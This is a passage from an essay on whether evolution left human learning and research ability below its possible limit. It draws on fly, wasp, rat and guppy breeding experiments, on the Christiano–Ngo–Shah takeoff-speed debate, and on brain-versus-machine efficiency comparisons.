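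A toy example with invented numbers shows how selection for fitness can leave research ability lower than it could be. Let x be the amount of brain that an animal devotes to learning. Suppose the benefits of this tissue add 4√x to fitness and its drawbacks subtract x, so that fitness is 4√x − x, which peaks at 4 when x = 4. Suppose also that research ability equals √x, so that better learning benefits fitness and research in the same proportion. At the fitness peak, research ability is 2. At x = 9 it would be 3, which is 50 percent higher, but fitness would fall from 4 to 3. Selection would not favor that increase, because the drawbacks of more brain tissue lower fitness but not research ability.

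Fitness hardly changes close to its peak, so some extra research ability would have lowered it very little. Moving from x = 4 to x = 4.4 raises research ability by almost 5 percent and lowers fitness by only a quarter of one percent. This is a reason to expect some gap in almost any case, but its size depends on the shapes of the curves, which nobody knows for real brains.

The gap in this example is one of quantity, so an AI developer could close it by buying more computers, without improving the learning algorithm. The example therefore gives little evidence about how much better than the brain's a learning algorithm could be. That depends on a different kind of tradeoff, where a change to how the brain learns would help with research but reduce fitness. The mathematics of the peak is the same, except that x stands for a feature of the algorithm, such as the strength of one of its inductive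 biases.

The drawbacks of a larger brain may explain a good deal about brain size in other primates. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that if almost any species would benefit from being cleverer, most of the variation in relative brain size could come from differences in how well species avoid these drawbacks. On that view, a monkey may have a small brain because the drawbacks of a larger one would outweigh the benefits, even if more intelligence would still be useful.

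### How much better allocation could add

A brain could fall short at research by using most of its resources for other things. The following budget model sets an upper limit on the gains from better allocation. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose a brain has a fixed supply of neurons, energy and learning time, and uses 10 percent of it for research. Using all of it for research would increase the resources for research tenfold. If ability is proportional to resources, research ability would also increase tenfold. If returns diminish, so that ability rises with the square root of resources, it would increase by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Both figures are upper limits, because even a full-time researcher's brain needs some of its resources for other functions, such as breathing and avoiding danger.

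The assumption that the other 90 percent contributes nothing to research is also too extreme. Memory, language and planning serve many tasks, including research. The more of the budget goes to such shared abilities, the less research would gain from reallocating it.

| Share of the budget already useful for research | Largest gain, proportional returns | Largest gain, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
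| 1% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The model also applies to training efficiency. If only 10 percent of the brain is useful for research, a machine that copied just that part would match the brain's research ability with a tenth of the computation, whatever the returns. If 70 percent is useful, the machine would need 70 percent of the computation, a much smaller saving.

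Correcting the mismatch could therefore yield gains of several orders of magnitude only if almost none of the brain contributes to research, or if a different learning algorithm could get much more research skill from the same neurons and years. The first is hard to believe, since the brain can learn algebraic topology. The budget model doesn't limit gains of the second kind, because it holds the learning algorithm fixed.

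### Flies bred for learning

These models predict that animals should have some unused capacity for better learning, that using it should have drawbacks, and that the gains may spread to tasks nobody selected for. Breeding experiments can test these predictions in species with short generations.

Kawecki and Frédéric Mery gave fruit flies two jellies to lay their eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. The researchers then put out fresh jellies without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour every generation, so an inborn liking for one fruit gave no lasting advantage, but flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter left more offspring.

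This differs usefully from picking the best learners by hand. Selection favored better learning only if it led to more eggs overall, much as it would in the wild, so a fly that learned well but laid few eggs had no advantage.

At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations did, while unselected control populations still did not. The control flies could learn, but they needed three to five 45-minute sessions with quinine before their choices measurably changed, while the selected flies needed only one. With enough sessions, the controls did just as well. The selected flies still avoided the bitter flavour after three hours, whereas the controls had lost most of their response after one.

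Mery, Kawecki and others then tested whether the improvement carried over to a different task. They exposed flies to one odour while shaking the tube violently, then to another without shaking, and let them choose between the two in a T-shaped maze. The smells were new, the unpleasant experience involved a different sense, and the flies didn't lay eggs. They also didn't have to do anything to learn the association, whereas in the original task they had to land on the jelly and taste it. The selected flies did substantially better than the controls and still remembered the shaking better 24 hours later, even though selection had only required them to remember for about six hours.

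Kawecki concludes that selection had improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences. In terms of Lande's equation, learning about bitter jelly and learning about shaken tubes have a positive genetic covariance. This is evidence of a by-product, but in both tasks the flies had to link a smell with something unpleasant. The experiment doesn't show that they got better at learning from rewards or at finding their way.

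### What the flies gave up

Kawecki considers two possible reasons why wild flies had not already become better learners: they might have lacked the necessary genetic variation, or better learning might have had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. The experiment rules out a lack of variation, because flies descended from an ordinary wild population improved within a year or two.

Under comfortable conditions, the selected flies grew as large and as fast as the controls and laid as many eggs when young. But their fertility declined faster with age, and they lived shorter lives, by 15 percent for females and 10 percent for males. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where few flies live long enough to grow old.

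The more serious drawback appeared when food was scarce. The researchers put larvae in vials with a standard competitor strain, identifiable by its white eyes, and too little food for all of them. Control flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies only about 55 percent in theirs. A gene variant that helps adults find the right fruit is of little use to flies that starve as larvae. The researchers ruled out inbreeding as the explanation for the lower survival by crossing separate populations.

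The tradeoffs also appeared when researchers selected for other traits. Flies bred to develop on very poor food became worse learners. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 percent worse than their controls early in life, though the difference disappeared with age. It would be hard to explain these results by an accident in the original experiment, since nobody was selecting for learning. However, resistance to parasites that attack the larvae did not trade off against learning.

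Selection for better learning did much less harm in wasps. *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs on fly pupae, and *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes how researchers let females do this on a yellow or blue background. A day later they gave each female a choice between the two colours and bred from those that picked the colour they had trained on. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations. Yet *What are the costs of learning?* reports no difference between selected and control wasps in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or fertility. The only sign of harm was that learning gradually declined to its original level after selection stopped, which suggests that the better learners had a slight disadvantage that the researchers did not measure. Wild wasps could evidently have evolved to learn faster with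 little harm, but the benefit must have been smaller than the harm.

The oldest experiment of this kind began in the 1920s, when the psychologist Robert Tryon ran rats through a maze with 17 choice points. He counted each rat's errors, then bred the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. By the seventh generation the two groups, which came to be called "maze-bright" and "maze-dull", hardly overlapped, and further selection added little. In the 1940s, Lloyd Searle compared their descendants on about 30 measures, and the dull rats did as well as or better than the bright rats on some of the tests. The bright rats seemed more motivated by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and less motivated to escape from water.

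Selection for performance on a learning task can also favour appetite, boldness or anything else that raises the score. Hunting success also depends on more than reasoning, so selection for hunting could have improved research ability much less than it improved hunting.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues selected guppies for brain size instead of performance, which makes their experiment more relevant to human evolution in one respect. Since a brain can only be weighed after death, they let each pair breed first, then dissected the parents and compared brain weight with body length. They continued one set of lines with the offspring of the pairs that had the largest brains for their body length, and another with the offspring of the pairs that had the smallest. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 percent between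 the two sets.

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of whether female fish could tell cards with two symbols from cards with four. In training, food appeared next to only one of the two numbers. In the test there was no food, and the researchers recorded which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. Large-brained fish also had fewer offspring, and their guts were smaller, by 8 percent in females and 20 percent in males.

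The males showed no such advantage in the number test, perhaps because food matters less to them than mates do. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, therefore put a female at the end of a maze and ran 36 males through it once a day for two weeks. In the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average to reach her and small-brained males took 86. The groups had not differed significantly on the first day, and other tests had found no difference in swimming speed. But the evidence for faster learning is weaker than the final times suggest, because the difference between the two learning curves was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the first day.

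Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, found that large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, although large- and small-brained adults reached the same size. The large-brained fish did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

The one clear benefit to set against these costs was that large-brained females survived predators better. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, stocked six artificial streams with 800 guppies each and added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. Thirteen weeks later, about 50 percent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44 percent of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no difference to male survival, possibly because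 large-brained males are more colourful and easier for predators to see. Whether a larger brain raises fitness overall would therefore depend on the number of predators, the amount of food and the sex of the fish.

### The dispute over the number test

Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the number test had measured learning ability. Several of their objections concern hunger. Small-brained fish might not have eaten during training and so never had a chance to learn, or large-brained fish might have needed more food and therefore practised more. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the experiment, so all of them must have eaten. In a separate test with 24 females, they found no significant difference in willingness to eat.

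That test is weak because twenty-four fish are too few to rule out a modest difference. In the later feeding study, large-brained females ate about 47 pellets per meal and small-brained females about 37. This difference was not significant either, but it was in the direction that Healy and Rowe's hunger explanation requires. The maze experiment answers the objection better because its reward was a mate.

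Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained fish might simply prefer four symbols to two. Kotrschal and colleagues had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference. Healy and Rowe pointed out that these were different individuals, but both groups came at random from the same three pairs of lines, so a strong inborn preference should have appeared in both, though a weaker one could have gone undetected.

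Another objection was that the researchers trained the fish with four small symbols or two large ones, then tested them with symbols of equal size. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that this is a standard way to make sure fish respond to number instead of size, and that a confusing test could explain why two groups performed alike but not why one did better. Healy and Rowe also wondered whether fish with larger brains might rely more on sight and so notice the symbols more easily. The team answered that the relative sizes of the brain regions did not differ between the lines. On balance, the reply deals with most of the specific objections, and together with the maze it makes better learning the most likely explanation. It doesn't establish the team's broader claim that brain size is a good measure of intelligence in general.

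### More learning, but no new strategy

A later experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to testing general learning ability. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal*, trained 96 females from the seventh generation to push aside a red or yellow disc to reach food. After 30 trials they swapped the rewarded colour, then repeated the swap ten times. An animal that learns only which colour is rewarded has to start again after every swap, but one that learns the rule "when this colour stops giving food, try the other one" gets faster with each swap. Some birds and mammals do get faster.

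Both groups learned the first colour about equally well. After a swap, large-brained females learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after most swaps, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as a sign of better memory for the old colour. But neither group learned the rule. Both made more errors as the swaps went on, and by the end their choices were only somewhat better than chance.

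Boussard and colleagues conclude that differences in brain size within a species mostly change how much an animal learns and remembers, not what kind of learning it can do. But the lines differed by only about 12 to 15 percent in relative brain size. Fish also rarely improve over repeated swaps, so measuring that improvement can't reveal much about differences between the lines. The result is a reason not to assume that a bigger brain comes with a better learning algorithm, but it doesn't show what a much larger increase in brain size would do.

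### From breeding experiments to human research

The fly experiment makes it more plausible that human research ability arose as a by-product. Within a couple of dozen generations, selecting flies for one learning task also improved their performance on another that relied on different senses and behaviour. Our ancestors went through thousands of generations in which learning affected survival. If even part of the learning ability they gained was general, their descendants could have had a great deal of research ability before anyone had a use for it.

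It is unclear how much selection for tracking prey would have changed the ability to prove theorems, because these tasks differ much more than the flies' tasks with bitter jelly and shaken tubes. Geneticists would need the genetic correlation, r_A, for the ancestral population, which can't be obtained from flies or guppies. Measurements in people alive today would not settle it either, since schooling affects how those people turn out, and a response to selection over many generations is not evidence about genetic differences between living people.

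The experiments also support the claim that natural selection leaves learning ability below what is possible. Wild flies and wasps already had genetic variants that could have made them learn faster, and the most likely reason they didn't evolve to do so is that the harm to survival or reproduction would have outweighed the benefit. The same could easily be true of people. But the three- to five-fold reduction in training time can't be used to estimate the possible gain in humans, because the flies showed no detectable learning in the test before selective breeding. The plateaus in flies and rats also don't show how far learning could improve. Most of the flies' improvement came in the first 20 generations, and a breeding population of a few hundred animals probably used up its useful genetic variation before reaching the limits of what a fly's brain could do.

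For AI, the most important unknown is how the selected animals became better learners. If their brains use a better learning algorithm, then natural selection had left improvements to the algorithm unused, and the argument for large headroom depends on that. If their brains learn in the same way but use more energy or tissue, the nearest equivalent in a machine is more computing power. The harm to starving larvae and the smaller guts of large-brained guppies are at least compatible with the second explanation. Kawecki says the next step is to find the mechanism behind these drawbacks.

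## Chimpanzees, humans and a change in what selection rewarded

Breeders can transform a trait within a few dozen generations once they start selecting for it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks natural selection did something similar to our ancestors. For most of ape evolution, skill at technology or at building on what others knew made little difference to fitness. Once it began to matter in one lineage, selection improved it quickly.

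Christiano (2018) developed this idea in *Takeoff speeds*, which argues about how fast AI will improve. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the human brain is only about three times as large, yet humans build nuclear reactors while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Some forecasters infer that AI could also jump very suddenly from modestly useful to far more capable than people, which they call a fast takeoff. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth on record.

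### Christiano's argument

A chimpanzee's survival and breeding depend mostly on abilities other than making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. The two sets of abilities must overlap somewhat, or humans could never have evolved. But Christiano thinks the overlap is small enough that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at all three activities. Those changes would have brought little benefit, so selection had not made them. When circumstances changed and the benefit grew, the easy improvements were still available, so progress was fast. On this account, humans rose suddenly because selection began to reward these abilities more, so their rise is not evidence that intelligence itself improves in jumps.

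Christiano gives two reasons why selection did little to favour abilities that eventually proved so valuable. First, selection doesn't favour a skill for the benefits it will bring an animal's distant descendants. Second, although shared knowledge is extremely useful to a group, selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know.

This rests on a more general claim that a process makes steady progress on whatever it optimises, while other quantities can change abruptly. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gives the example of the number of books in the world. Nobody was trying to increase that number, so it rose abruptly when books became an efficient way to do something. People did care about how quickly information travels, and Christiano expects such measures to improve more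 smoothly.

Christiano also told 80,000 Hours that a brain only as clever as a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably do much better at them than humans. Christiano compares this to chess, where a simple program beats any human while using a tiny fraction of the computation in a human brain. Christiano accepts that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but thinks it is still far from what brains evolved to do. Christiano guesses that a purpose-built brain at least ten times smaller than ours would dramatically speed up technological progress, and that one 100 or 1,000 times smaller might too.

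These claims about room for improvement go well beyond the argument about chimpanzees, which gives no basis for a number. The factors of ten to 1,000 come from intuition and the comparison with chess, but chess has exact rules that let a program search through moves very quickly.

### Why other species lack advanced culture

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Ngo concentrates on culture, because building on other people's knowledge is a large part of intellectual work, and because it is easier to picture an early form of culture than an early form of science. Chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills. What they mostly lack are cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

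- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose other skills are below human level (40 percent).
- Selection does not directly favour them in such a species (45 percent).
- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15 percent).

Only the explanation that selection did not favour culture fits Christiano's argument well. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, speakers can lie, and listeners may never return the favour. An individual could therefore gain little from cultural skills that would greatly benefit the group. Ngo doubts this explanation mainly because many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives, and early culture could have evolved the same way. Still, Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

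If cultural skills were too complex, changing what selection rewarded would not have helped much by itself. Infants' ability to learn a language is sophisticated, and it may have needed a long period of selection for other cognitive skills first.

The idea that culture was not useful depends on how accurately animals copy each other. Ngo illustrates this with a chain of learners, each copying a skill from the one before. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the chain ends at the first failure, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − p). That average is 10 at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. A small improvement in copying can therefore make skills last much longer, which gives later learners more time to improve them.

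One reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so better copying might save one skill after another from being lost, without a single moment when culture as a whole takes off. Ngo accepted the point but thought accurate copying matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

### Copying accuracy in models and experiments

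Ngo's example simplifies a simulation result from Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). Their simulated group begins with two of ten basic cultural traits. At each step, the group invents another basic trait, combines two traits it has, modifies one or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with many different mixtures of these four events. They used the rate of loss as a stand-in for copying accuracy, since accurately copied traits last longer.

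Complex culture built up only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it increased sharply as that share fell from 50 percent to 40 percent. Alone, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in how rich the culture became. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect.

The threshold depends largely on how events are counted in the model. Three kinds of event add a trait and one removes a trait, so a group's collection can't keep growing if more than half the events are losses. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most, so its importance is not only a result of the counting. But the position of the threshold doesn't show which side of it chimpanzees are on, and the researchers noted that nobody had measured copying accuracy in any species.

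Experiments with people support the general idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes laboratory studies in which participants in a chain make paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets, each learning from those before them. Their products are more likely to keep improving when participants can use teaching or language, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. Pigeons that fly with experienced partners can also improve a route over successive "generations", and many researchers accept this as a simple form of cumulative culture, according to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*.

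### Whether selection failed or was aimed elsewhere

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo's essay that it is misleading to ask whether evolution overlooked culture. Shah compares evolution's case to that of a physicist who has never studied abstract algebra, needs it for work on general relativity, and learns it quickly because of years of practice with related mathematics. The physicist's skill at algebra rises sharply while their skill at physics grows steadily, but nobody would say they had been failing at algebra before. Shah argues that evolution likewise was not failing to produce culture, because it was not selecting for culture.

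Shah then asks whether a monkey with a mutation for a little early culture would have more children. If not, selection would not have favoured the mutation, even if it was a step towards technology. This also weakens the contrast between Ngo's first two explanations, because culture could do nothing for a monkey's fitness and still be what someone breeding monkeys for technology would want.

Models give some support to Shah's doubt about the monkey. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, published as *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions when copying was more than 85 percent accurate, but only if social learning was already common. When most individuals began by learning alone, copying had to be close to 100 percent accurate. These thresholds may be too high, because the team deliberately set conditions against social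 learning. Other models also contain a fitness valley, in which the first steps towards relying on culture lower fitness although later steps would raise it. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also attributes the rarity of cumulative culture to strict conditions. In its model, accurate copying evolves when individual learning is infrequent and carries a large fitness penalty, and evolves more reliably when traits are simple and problems are easy.

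Ngo replies that culture eventually raises fitness a great deal. One can therefore describe evolution either as not optimising for culture or as optimising poorly for fitness, as Christiano had already noted. Shah agrees that the second description isn't wrong but finds it unhelpful for making predictions.

The two descriptions are roughly equivalent as accounts of the past, but they have different implications for how much room for improvement remains today. If a fitness valley held culture back, the problem was weak evolutionary search, and it ended once our ancestors crossed the valley. But if the traits that help with research differ from those that increase fitness, that mismatch remains even after the valley has been crossed.

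### Smooth progress and headroom are separate questions

Christiano concludes that AI will improve fairly smoothly because developers will reward usefulness all along, with no late change of target like the one in human evolution. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that this depends on how performance varies across possible designs and how the search moves among them. If small changes don't improve a system until it reaches a very different design, progress can be abrupt even when developers optimise directly for usefulness.

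Ngo adds that developers overlook things too. For example, the field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work, much as skills that evolved for reproduction carried over to mathematics. If insights are worth more when more computing power is available, an insight found late could cause a larger jump than the same insight found early.

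Ngo thought there was a 50 percent chance that there were simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that humans would continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to AI. Christiano's argument seemed to need both to be true, so a reader inferred that Ngo should be about 85 percent confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because a long chain of rebuttals leaves out too many other considerations.

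The headroom argument doesn't depend on whether progress is gradual or sudden, because software could become a thousand times better than the brain through ten successive doublings or through one discovery. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's case for smooth progress. He thinks that chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because their intelligence isn't general, and that a small change to an ape brain produced much wider generality. In his view, a brain that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals could then solve the problems of a nuclear power station without further redesign.

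But Yudkowsky accepts that neither species was selected for generality. He also finds it very plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than the ape brains from which humans evolved. The two therefore largely agree on the point most relevant to headroom, but disagree about whether the path to better systems is gradual. Yudkowsky's account does give some support to defenders of the human brain, because a general learner selected for making hand-axes might lose little when it turns to physics.

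### A late and partial shift

The chimpanzee argument shows at most that selection had left easy improvements to an ape's brain unmade. Selection made some of them as humans evolved, so it doesn't follow that the human brain has as many left. How many remain depends on how long ago selection began to reward different abilities and how much closer those abilities are to the ones research requires.

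A variant of the earlier toy example, again with invented numbers, separates these two effects. Let c be a feature of how a brain learns, such as how readily it copies others, and let fitness be 2w√c − c, where w measures how much the feature matters. Fitness then peaks at c = w². If culture becomes important and w rises from 1 to 3, the peak moves from 1 to 9. A population that has reached only 4 because the shift came late still has easy improvements available. If w would be 5 under selection for research, the best value is 25, so even a population that has reached its peak at 9 falls short because the shift was partial. If research ability rises with √c, moving from 9 to 25 would raise it from 3 to 5.

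Selection may not have started rewarding cultural skill very late. Lewis and Laland report that *Homo erectus* or a close relative was making hand-axes by 1.8 million years ago, and that many archaeologists think these people relied heavily on accumulated knowledge. That was about 72,000 generations ago, at 25 years per generation. Ngo counts a change as simple if moderately strong selection could produce it in roughly 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. Unless selection for cultural skill was very weak, it has had time to produce many such changes. Language and abstract thought are recent, which is a separate reason to expect crude design. Modern science is only about 16 generations old, so selection has had almost no time to respond to it, even if scientists did have more children.

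More importantly, the shift was only partial, since learning a craft from one's elders differs from discovering something they don't know. In some of the laboratory studies in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people improved a technology over several generations without correctly understanding why it worked, because selectively copying successful solutions was enough. A forager who left out steps in preparing a poisonous root to find out which ones mattered might learn something, but could also die. Selection could therefore have favoured more trust in inherited methods than is good for research, although nobody has measured the size of that effect.

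Evolution would have left no easy improvements only if three conditions held. First, research would have to draw on almost the same abilities that made foragers good at hunting, toolmaking and learning from each other. Second, selection would have to have finished improving the way brains use those abilities. Third, whatever stopped selection from going further would have to limit the amount of brain tissue, as energy and difficult births do, and not the choice of learning algorithm. The long history of toolmaking makes it plausible that selection had enough time. There is much less evidence that research and foraging use nearly the same abilities, or about what stopped selection.

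An improvement that is easy for selection may be hard for AI developers, who have no working brain to modify. Ngo suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could bring chimpanzees huge gains in fitness.

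## Tasks with and without a long history of selection

If selection did little for research ability, AI developers should find it easier to overtake people at research and other recent skills than at much older ones such as seeing and walking. Machines can now do many of the things people do, so comparing their progress on old and recent skills gives an indirect test. A direct test would mean rerunning evolution with research as its target, which nobody can do.

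### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described roughly this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but researchers struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalls that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks, but when programmed to reason, they performed only as well as a single human beginner. Computers given a camera and a mechanical arm took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and often failed.

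Moravec's explanation is that animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger, so selection has refined perception and movement until they feel effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it seems especially difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

Erdil partly agrees but points out that age alone can't explain the difference. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argued in December 2024 that selection highly optimises a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it raised fitness considerably. Age matters because selection is slow. Even in laboratory experiments where antibiotic resistance is extremely valuable to bacteria, it can take hundreds of generations to become common. Seeing and moving meet both conditions.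 Communication is old, but being better at it did little for an animal whose companions were bad at it. The general reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent to have been highly optimised.

Erdil therefore forecast that AI would early on take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, as well as software engineering, art that needs no physical skill and much of senior management. Replacing car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer. This forecast was unusual. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) notes that a well-known study of jobs had treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for language models to automate.

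Age is the less important of Erdil's two conditions for explaining weak reasoning. Moravec's 100,000 years is about 4,000 human generations, many more than bacteria need to become resistant or than Kawecki's fruit flies needed to become better learners. Selection could have improved abstract reasoning considerably in that time if reasoning had greatly affected fitness. Erdil also assumes that there were better designs to find. If evolution had quickly found the best way to do something, more time would not have improved it. Erdil treats AI's poor performance at some old skills as evidence, though not decisive, that the extra time did help.

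### Three tasks measured in FLOP

The brain uses its computing capacity far better on some tasks than on others. The comparison below sets Carlsmith's middle estimate of that capacity, 1e15 FLOP per second, against the computing power a machine needs for the same task.

Mental arithmetic is the most extreme case. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications and about 100 additions. Moravec estimates that people calculate at about one digit a second, so this would take about 200 seconds even for someone who never lost track. In that time the brain could perform 2e17 FLOP, whereas a machine working digit by digit would need about 200 operations for the same multiplication.

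The modern chess program Stockfish 8 still plays at a rating of roughly 2830 when slowed to 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 1994 desktop processor. That is close to the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. At 17 million instructions a second, its rating is about 2470, just below the 2500 required of a grandmaster, so around 20 million should be enough for grandmaster level. These ratings come from games between programs, and the slowed-down program had far more memory than a 1994 computer. But recollections from the period are fairly consistent with them. In the chess programming forum thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, lkaufman recalls a program that played fast games at grandmaster level around 1990 on a 25-megahertz machine.

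Of the three skills, only object recognition has a long history of selection. Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, a neural network that names the main object in a picture, uses about 1e10 FLOP per image. If a person takes a tenth of a second to recognise an object and uses a tenth of the brain, the brain's capacity for the task is 1e13 FLOP.

| Task | Brain's capacity | Machine's requirement | Ratio |
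|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | 2e17 FLOP | 200 digit operations | 1e15 |
| One second of grandmaster chess | 1e15 FLOP | 2e7 instructions | 5e7 |
| Recognising an object | 1e13 FLOP | 1e10 FLOP | 1e3 |

An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is trivial compared with factors of millions. Using the low or high end of Carlsmith's range for the brain would change all three ratios by the same factor of 100, so their order would stay the same. The ratio for vision is probably too high, because a person who glances at an object also learns how far away it is, whether it is moving and how to pick it up.

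This is the order Moravec's explanation predicts. However, each ratio also depends on how good the machine's program is, and an older calculation shows how much that matters. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer would need 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to do the work of the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that. Moravec therefore found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency.

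Stockfish 8 needs only 68 MIPS to play about as well, so the same reasoning would now put Kasparov's efficiency at about one in 1.5 million. The estimate fell only because programmers found better methods.

### Why poor use of the brain is not poor learning

A pocket calculator does arithmetic a million billion times more efficiently than the brain, but it has no learning algorithm. Engineers designed its circuits, and programmers wrote Stockfish 8 in much the same way. Neither machine's success is evidence that any learner is better than the brain, so these ratios don't measure how much a better learning algorithm could improve on the brain's.

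The ratios mostly measure how badly the brain's existing circuits suit the task. A person can't reassign neurons from the visual system to long multiplication. Moravec imagines a surgeon who could rewire a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. With the same amount of tissue, that brain would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as early computers. Arithmetic also consists of long chains of exact steps, which neurons handle poorly because they are slow, a physical constraint that has nothing to do with selection.

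The brain can learn a skill efficiently even when it performs the finished skill inefficiently. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained by playing about 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, or 67 times fewer. The comparison is rough, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human and people also learn from books and teachers, but the brain evidently learns a great deal from each game.

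The learning algorithm may still cause part of the waste. People who practise mental arithmetic for years get faster, but far less than a trillion times faster, and a better algorithm might give a practised skill more of the brain or build more efficient circuits for it. The ratios can't separate the algorithm's contribution from that of slow neurons and tissue committed to other work. No ratio can be calculated for research, because nobody knows how little computation it requires. Comparing learning algorithms would require measuring training efficiency instead.

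### Differences between people

Erdil's second argument relies on differences between people rather than on machines. Strong selection removes inferior variants, so people should differ little in the skills that mattered most to fitness. Erdil writes that genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times more efficient than another's, but they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. If so, such large differences in research ability would suggest that selection on it was weak.

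Erdil thinks this also explains why Moravec's paradox is surprising. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the rest, so chess looks harder than walking. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that humans in general are bad at chess and that Magnus Carlsen is just much better than most of them. Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best person after equal training as one signal of which tasks AI will take over first.

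Genetics gives the argument only limited support, because mutation keeps creating new variation. Let u be the chance that a gene mutates into a damaged version in one generation, and let s be the fraction by which one damaged copy lowers fitness. Selection removes damaged copies as fast as mutation adds them when their frequency is about

q = u/s

Suppose u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1 percent, so that q is 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 genes affect a skill, and each person has two copies of each gene, the average person carries two damaged copies. About one person in seven has none, and one in twenty has five or more. These differences persist however long selection continues.

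If selection is ten times stronger, so that s is 10 percent, the average falls to 0.2 damaged copies and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.45. Erdil is therefore right that stronger selection reduces variation, all else being equal. But if the skill depends on 10,000 genes instead of 1,000, the average is two again and people differ as much as before. Most human genes are active in the brain, so a mental skill could vary a lot between people even if selection on it had been strong.

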